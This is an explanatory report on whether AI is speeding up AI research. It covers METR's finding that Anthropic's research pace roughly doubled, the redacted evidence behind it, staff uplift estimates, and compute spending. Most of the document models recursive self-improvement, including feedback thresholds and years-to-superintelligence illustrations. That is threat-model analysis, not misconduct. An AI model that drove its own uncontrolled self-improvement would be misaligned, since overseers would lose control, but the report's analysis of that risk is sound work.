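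Anthropic had already reported a factor of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. METR calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most employees could use it.

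METR had not expected the pace of a company's AI research to double. Research has diminishing returns and depends on ever more computing power, so a company has to keep increasing its inputs just to maintain its pace. Doubling that pace would require a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that the pace had probably doubled for well-specified tasks. They were less sure about work with vaguer goals.

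### How the figure changes with the method

METR's central estimate is one of several that fit the public facts.

| Way of estimating the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|
| AECI growth since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other laboratories | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
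| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |

The second and third rows come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The drop to 1.4 matters most because it suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up. In a hypothetical example, if Anthropic went from 12 points a year to 24 while its rivals went from 18 to 24, Anthropic's pace would double while its rivals' pace would rise by only a third. METR warns that it may be overestimating the acceleration if Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 was unusually low.

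Epoch's public index, which covers released models from all the main developers, does not show the pace of progress doubling either. Its frontier score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and the start of September 2026. This does not refute METR, because the index leaves out unreleased models and most of the evidence for faster progress is recent. But it does mean that any doubling at one company has not yet extended to the field as a whole.

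The fourth row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), in which the LessWrong commenter dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the scores well. This matters for forecasts because if Anthropic gained several points at once by moving to a larger type of model, it can't count on gaining them again next year. METR's data rule out a jump with no change in slope, as dprkay acknowledges, so progress still accelerated substantially even on this more cautious reading.

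The new training method behind reasoning models could explain some of the acceleration. Epoch AI tested four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including its own index and METR's time horizon. Two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. So a change in training methods can produce an acceleration at least as large as the one METR found, without AI doing any of the research. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, in the middle of METR's baseline period, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the new training method from any effect of AI doing research.

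The AECI also favours tasks with clear answers. Models can get better at those without improving as much at choosing a research direction or judging an ambiguous result. METR lists this as another way it might be overestimating progress, but also gives reasons it might be underestimating it. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

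### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without this additional help from AI, the pace would have been 1.18, so the help made research about 1.6 times as fast. AI's total effect is probably somewhat larger, because Anthropic already used AI before October 2025.

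The 80% figure is a judgement, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute had already been growing for years, so continued growth at the same rate would not explain a steeper line.

That partly answers the critics who say Anthropic bought its progress with more chips. But the exclusion covers only training compute, and a company can also speed up research by paying for more experiments or more agents. If each new gain requires spending more on agents, the acceleration is real but will last only as long as the company can keep increasing its spending.

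People still direct the work. Employees at the company told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Researchers there described "signs of life" that this could change soon. METR's finding is therefore about AI that assists researchers, and it provides little evidence of how fast a laboratory would move without them.

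METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its least certain conclusions. Its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Even without a serious shortage, a company's progress could stop accelerating within the year.

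### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

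Readers can inspect the AECI trend and draw other lines through it, as dprkay did, but they can't see how fast training compute grew, how much more efficient the algorithms became, or why METR found no serious bottleneck. The 80% estimate is especially hard to check because readers would need to know what else changed at Anthropic in late 2025, and Anthropic has chosen not to reveal what is driving the speed-up.

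Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a training method secret, but a weaker one for withholding totals such as the growth in compute, because a competitor would learn less from them.

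thezvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. The missing pages could therefore leave a reader less certain as well as more alarmed. thezvi would like Congress to obtain the full report, if necessary by subpoena.

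McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, though he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links its safety measures to what its models can do.

### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower, and METR criticised the evidence for them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because the survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument overlooked the important possibility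 that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It had become less confident about this because new models were scoring so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

The private version of the same risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

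The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so it can't settle whether research had doubled in speed. That question mattered because Anthropic treats a large acceleration as a reason for stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted the November assessment and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

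In September, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more but did not find a sustained doubling. METR's later assessment put it at 1.9. Anthropic's research may have sped up further in the autumn, or the newest internal models may have raised the estimate after the fact. The second explanation seems likelier for at least part of the change, because METR's figure covers the whole period since October 2025.

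Anthropic also measures how much of its work AI does. More than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 came from Claude. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1% of its research and development work in February and 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated these figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

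Six months is a short time to project a trend from, especially since AI will probably take over the easiest work first. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. And AI doing a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress.

Claude's 52-fold speed-up of training code is a measure of speed, but it covers only one task, which a program can score. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's coding figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public. The filing gives Anthropic a reason to present its progress favourably, though METR has since confirmed the broad direction of that progress from internal data.

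### Why a twelvefold uplift can mean a doubled pace

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. This was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company as a whole moves only twice as fast, which may seem strange if the estimates are right.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into answering them. The question is also harder than it sounds. Under Redwood Research's demanding interpretation, a fourfold uplift means the company would be equally happy to lose all its AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings as well as coding. Someone answering a quick poll is more likely to think of the tasks the model does best, and may count work that would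 not have been worth doing without it.

Developers' own impressions of how much AI speeds them up can be unreliable. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced developers a total of 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Those developers used much weaker models than today's, so the result no longer shows how useful AI is, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

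METR (2026) had newer data by February. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, although the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits saved only about 4%, and that interval also included zero. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some did not submit the tasks that AI would have helped with most. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit, and its design became less useful as AI improved.

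But suppose that the twelvefold figure is accurate for the work it describes. The pace of the company could still merely double. If AI makes 80% of research labour 12 times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged, then by Amdahl's law the speed-up of all the labour is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75.

Progress also depends on computing power for experiments. A common simplification gives labour and computing power equal weight, so progress grows with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, 3.75 times as much labour gives √3.75, or about 1.94, times as much progress. The shares in this example are invented, but they show that a twelvefold uplift and METR's estimate can both be right.

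By the same formula, a further rise in uplift would add little. An uplift of 6 on the same 80% of the work gives three times the labour and 1.73 times the progress. Doubling the uplift to 12 raises progress only to 1.94 times, because the fifth of the work done without AI then takes up most of the time. To go much faster, the company would have to use AI for that fifth too or run more experiments.

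Anthropic's code figures give another way to estimate uplift. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a METR note, Kwa (2026) concludes that if the new code were as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models he considered would imply an uplift of more than 2 for researchers from coding agents alone.

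One standard formula raises the increase in code to the power a, where a is coding's weight in research output:

uplift = 8^a

With a = 1/3, the uplift is 2, and with a = 1/2 it is about 2.8. The result depends heavily on code quality. If each new line is worth half as much as an old one, useful code has increased only fourfold, and the two uplifts fall to about 1.6 and 2.

Kwa stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. His estimate is also for a researcher's output, so the effect on the company's progress should be smaller. If every researcher produced 2.8 times as much, the square-root rule above implies that progress would be about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate of AI's contribution, though the two calculations have little in common except that they describe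 the same company.

### OpenAI's rating and its internal tasks

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which defines dangerous levels of capability. In 2025, the framework described this level as an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. A model can therefore reach this level while people still choose the projects and judge the results.

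The next level, Critical, is much closer to runaway self-improvement. A model reaches it by working as a superhuman research scientist, or by helping the company produce a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's estimated pace, about twice that of a somewhat later baseline, would fall well short of the second condition, which requires five times the 2024 pace.

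The High rating is based on how useful a model is to researchers, so it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. Naam thinks OpenAI's records of actual work, which show task length growing slowly, are better evidence than any benchmark. He says new data from Google on how its staff use AI support the same conclusion. In his view, benchmarks favour neat problems because a program has to be able to mark the answers, whereas most research inside a company is messier.

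His criticism and METR's finding are compatible, since METR limits its claim to well-specified tasks and to Anthropic. Models could be improving twice as fast at problems with clear answers while making slower progress at open-ended ones. Testing this would require data from Anthropic as detailed as OpenAI's, which Naam says Anthropic has not published. The best evidence for acceleration comes from a different company and a different kind of work than the best evidence against it.

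Comparisons with *AI 2027* have a similar mismatch. thezvi thinks Anthropic's acceleration is several months ahead of that scenario, while Naam finds OpenAI's task lengths far behind it. thezvi is comparing how fast a company makes progress, and Naam is comparing how long its models can work without help. A laboratory where people supervise thousands of short tasks could be ahead on the first measure and behind on the second.

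### Trends anyone can measure

METR's public time-horizon figures also show faster growth, although they give little evidence of the cause. In its January 2026 table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by others put the doubling time nearer four months. METR has not been able to measure horizons reliably beyond 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long.

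The trend is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed the data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. METR averages the times of people who succeed, which ignores failed attempts and treats a rough average as exact. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%.

The horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would affect every model about equally, so it would shift the trend line without changing its slope. But if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR reports.

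*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that, in the public models in METR's November update, the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. This difficulty comes at a time when a change of pace would be most important to detect. A saturated test makes progress look slower than it is, and when developers replace it with harder tasks, there are few earlier results to compare with those of the latest models.

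Sales have no such ceiling, but their total can grow faster even when no single company does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total would have sped up simply because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Any index of the best available model can mislead in a similar way when the leading company changes.

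If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should eventually become more frequent outside the AI labs too. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for such an increase in public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms. No AI company controls these records, but they can miss advances made inside the companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI have little reason to publish a training method that gives them an advantage. A rise in reported security flaws may also mean only that more people are using AI to look for them.

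## Does the speed-up feed on itself or fade?

On current estimates, the speed-up would fade if companies stopped adding people and chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) estimate that the feedback from better models to faster research is about 60% as strong as it would have to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They call this estimate very rough and think the feedback has been getting stronger.

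A speed-up is recursive only if it leads to further speed-ups. Suppose AI tools cut the time a laboratory needs for a new generation of models from twelve months to six. If every later generation also takes six months, the pace of progress has doubled once and then stays constant. If the next generations take five months, then four, each model is helping to produce the next one sooner. A company that has just doubled its pace can't tell from the doubling alone which of these will happen.

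### The standard growth model

Most economists who study this start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β),

where S is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how well extra effort converts into progress. It is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate.

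AI matters here because R can now rise with S. A laboratory whose models need half as much computation can run twice as many of them as researchers on the same chips. If AI does all the research, R is proportional to S, and the equation becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up only if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

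Here is how long each doubling takes, in months, if β = 1 and the first one takes six months:

| Doubling | AI does the research, λ = 1.2 | AI does the research, λ = 0.7 | Research effort stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2nd | 5.2 | 7.4 | 12 |
| 3rd | 4.5 | 9.1 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.0 | 11.2 | 48 |
| 5th | 3.4 | 13.8 | 96 |

With λ = 1.2, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. All possible doublings together would take 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times as long as the first, which is less than four years. With λ = 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Progress never stops, and it is far faster than with fixed effort, but it keeps slowing down.

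The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how sharply. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, so a λ of 1.2 is convenient rather than realistic. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 7% less time than the last, and all of them together take about 15 times as long as the first.

In this model, a one-time speed-up fades. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year because a company keeps hiring people and buying chips, and then AI causes a one-time doubling in what that effort produces. With β = 1, the growth rate doubles at first, but the company also uses up the easier ideas sooner. The growth rate is only 20% above the old one after a year, and 6% above it after two. The company ends up with twice the efficiency it would otherwise have had, equal to about seven and a half months of progress at the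 old rate.

The model accounts for the number of AI researchers but not for improvements in their ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion, and something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. But the model favours a speed-up by assuming that an AI system that takes less computing power to train also takes less to run, and that more AI researchers can make progress without more computing power for their experiments.

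### Why efficiency cannot grow without limit

Taken literally, the λ = 1.2 case fits infinitely many doublings into less than four years. But a training run that takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations today would take about one operation after 82 doublings, so efficiency has to stop rising well before then. Training time would become a limit even sooner, because the 20th doubling would have to take about 13 days, and a single frontier training run takes weeks or months.

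Ord defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that growth can't reach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time stays fixed, no increase in the size of each improvement is enough.

Growth can also accelerate forever without any such date. If the second doubling took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter and so on, each doubling would be faster than the last, but the total time would still grow without limit. Ord argues that the usual models miss this kind of growth because they raise S to a fixed power, which allows almost nothing between steady exponential growth and growth that becomes infinite in a finite time.

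He doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. Such a model can be useful if it fits for a while, as an exponential fits the early growth of an animal population that later runs short of food. Genewein and colleagues also expect friction to bend the curve into an S shape, and say that nobody knows when this would happen to automated AI research.

How much progress accelerates before that point matters more than whether the equation goes to infinity. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guess that once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They put the chance of compressing more than ten years into one at about 20%.

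### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet measure r directly, because no laboratory has left all its research to AI. Economists estimate it from the past instead. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily,

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which covered industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues summarise it as showing that steady progress in those industries required ever more research effort. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho found that software progress also does not speed up when research effort stays fixed.

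Neither finding settles the question, though sceptics can cite both studies. Each finding implies that β is above zero, but r can still exceed 1 when it is. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, ideas keep getting harder to find, but the number of AI researchers grows fast enough to make up for it.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought find that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies an r above 1. In image recognition, one of their examples, the computation needed to run a leading system at a given accuracy fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017. The weak point is that they measure research effort by the number of researchers, who also had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments. If some of the progress came from that computing power, counting only people makes r look too high.

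The choice of data can move r to either side of 1. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They also report that staff numbers at frontier laboratories have grown two- to threefold a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Dividing the growth rates gives the following values of r:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r if effort doubles every year | r if effort triples every year |
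|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

A range from 0.4 to 3.3 covers both a slow fade and a very rapid acceleration. The top two rows also suggest that some methods help mainly in large training runs. Forethought considers whether software would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r and could very plausibly prevent a runaway based on software alone.

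### How strong the feedback is today

Even a reliable value of r would not describe the present, because AI does only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into three links and multiply them:

feedback = r × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency).

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and avoid the term RSI.

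They take r to be 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on Epoch's index, the ECI, and find that it has risen by about 4.5 points for every doubling of training compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, those 4.5 points must lead to another doubling of efficiency for the loop to sustain itself. With r = 1, that requires twice the research effort, or roughly 15% more for each point.

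Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research as a whole 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's staff came to report that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

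With 9%, the feedback is about 0.6. If people and chips stayed fixed and β were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last. With no feedback, it would take twice as long as the last. If companies keep adding people and chips at a steady rate, AI amplifies the effect of those additions. Each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times what the added people and chips would achieve alone. By the same formula, feedback of 0.5, which is half of what a runaway requires, would eventually double a laboratory's pace of progress.

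The 9% could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineers' work, which is just part of the research effort. Staff also reported that uplift for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points run to Opus 4.8. These problems mostly suggest that the true number is below 9%.

But averaging over 16 points could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 10% in total, and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those last eight would have added more than 17%, and the feedback would already be past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near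 future.

The link between capability and research effort is the least certain of the three. In a METR note, two of the paper's co-authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call its calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming. A randomised trial could measure the link by giving some research teams a newer model than others and comparing their progress. Most uplift studies instead compare AI with no AI.

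The calculation also leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better models. Economic loops like this one add to the others, so progress could accelerate by itself even if the software loop were too weak to cause that alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger loops, which run through the whole economy, to be slower.

### Why an acceleration might stop

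Even if feedback were above 1 today, it might not stay there next year. If training involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one of them, Amdahl's law limits the gain. A tenfold cut in the compute that process needs lets the laboratory do 82% more with the same chips, but a second tenfold cut adds only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of speed-up a growth spurt. It ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

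Some processes also have little room to improve. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. AI is likely to help most where results take little compute to check, as with kernels, and least with new architectures, which have more room to improve but take a lot of compute to test.

An experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible, shows how fast returns can fall. METR researchers measured how much an AI agent could speed up the training as they spent more on it, and compared this with human contributors, whose labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements cheaply but made little progress after a few thousand dollars. Although this was one run of one agent on a program that people had already optimised heavily, it is a reason to doubt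 that running many more copies of the same model would keep research accelerating. A better model, however, might find improvements that its predecessor could not.

### Naam's larger shortfall

Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself looks much more pessimistic than the one from Cunningham and colleagues, whose numbers imply a shortfall of less than a factor of 2. Most of the gap could come from different beliefs about uplift. Redwood Research put the uplift from Mythos at about 1.55 instead of 4. Putting both figures into the same calculation, with everything else unchanged, gives these shortfalls:

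| Uplift gained over 16 ECI points | Feedback too weak by a factor of | The same, if labour is half of research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (reported by Anthropic's staff) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 1.55 (Redwood Research) | 5.6 | 11 |

The last column accounts for faster employees not bringing more computing power for experiments. With Redwood's figure, the shortfall is close to Naam's range. Redwood's estimate is low-confidence, but it is the better one because it covers everything employees do and does not depend on a quick poll. The feedback was therefore probably further from sustaining itself in mid-2026 than the 9% suggests, unless most of the uplift came with the last few points.

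### Gain, delay and difficulty

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. Mikhail Burtsev applies the same idea to research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His reproduction number is

gain × closure / hardening.

Gain is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of further research. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model. Hardening is how much more difficult the next improvement has become. Improvements build on one another from cycle to cycle if the combined measure of these three factors is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

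The threshold is essentially the same as the one in Cunningham's paper, but Burtsev's model adds the delay between an improvement and the faster research it leads to. However much effort a laboratory puts in, the effect of an improvement can't grow by a factor greater than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect takes almost two years to double. Progress at a laboratory that had just crossed the threshold could therefore look ordinary, while a laboratory still below it could make rapid progress by buying many more chips.

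Burtsev also simulated how long AI would take to reach two levels of capability, which he labels AGI and superintelligence. He set the time to AGI without feedback at 24 years, to match expert surveys, then varied only the gain.

| Gain | Reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | Always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | Slightly above 1 for a while | 12.9 | 24.7 |
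| 15 | Far above 1, then falling | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has measured the gain, the closure or the hardening. In the second row, feedback never sustains itself but still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years, because small gains accumulate over a long time. In the third row, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back to 0.75 by the time AI reaches the AGI level. The acceleration is over by then, but the progress it produced remains. A new architecture or training method could open up more room for improvement and start another acceleration.

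Laboratories also learn from one another. Suppose that each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, so the two laboratories together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An estimate of the feedback inside one laboratory can therefore understate the total feedback.

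### What METR's later findings change

METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. That makes strong feedback more plausible, but the assessment gives few of the numbers these models need. The change in pace also makes the simple estimate of r less reliable, because dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort works only while both rates are steady. Efficiency may now be growing faster, but so is research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If an increase in effort on that scale explains the faster progress, r may be no higher than before.

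The staff polls in the assessment offer a rough check on the 9%. The uplift employees reported doubled in a few months. At Anthropic's recent pace, its own index would rise about seven points in three months. Doubling the uplift over seven points works out to about 10% per point, which is also below 15%, even if we take the polls at face value and assume the two indexes have similar scales.

Feedback of about 0.5 would also eventually double the pace, so a doubled pace does not show that Anthropic has passed the threshold. In the model with β = 1, though, a single boost would have faded noticeably within a year. If Anthropic's pace stayed doubled for a year, something probably kept boosting it, whether better models, more spending on agents or both.

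Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and how much their models contribute to discoveries. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the recent rise in some of Anthropic's growth rates comes from feedback getting stronger or from something else, such as another large increase in spending on agents.

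## Can research speed up without more computing power?

Research can speed up somewhat on a fixed supply of chips. The size of the speedup depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments, and the only estimates based on data from AI laboratories support opposite conclusions. Spending more on agents produces more ideas, but testing those ideas requires the same kind of chips that the agents run on.

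Experiments matter because no theory predicts exactly how a change in training will affect a large model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, reports that the researchers ran each stage of training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, several times with different learning rates and other settings. The theory of these stages is so undeveloped that they had to test which settings suited their base model. An AI doing this research would have had to run the same tests unless it could predict the results better than the researchers could.

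### Where the computing power goes

In 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on computing power for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users, according to Epoch AI. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. Epoch also had to guess how many years OpenAI's accounts spread its research costs over.

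Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026) compared it with OpenAI's in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share that went to final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
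| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The pattern also appears in a smaller project, the speech model Moshi. Its developers used 71% of their computing power to design the architecture and tune its settings, and less than 4% to train the final models, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

Serving users takes a growing share of OpenAI's computing power. In 2025 the company divided that power about evenly between users and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic, by contrast, serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion spent on computing in the first half of 2026, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated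 part of this split from the company's share prospectus.

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, from at least $1.2 billion to at least $5.9 billion. Some of that money paid for experiments and agents, so the company's doubled pace is not evidence that research can speed up without more chips.

Even people who expect runaway self-improvement expect experiments to need more computing power than the AIs doing the research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company that has automated its research will use 35% of its computing power for experiments, 20% to generate training data and 5–10% to run the AI researchers.

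### Combining labour and experiments

Economists describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a set of inputs yields. Let L be research labour, human or AI, and C be experiment compute. If both have equal weight, research effort is

R = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

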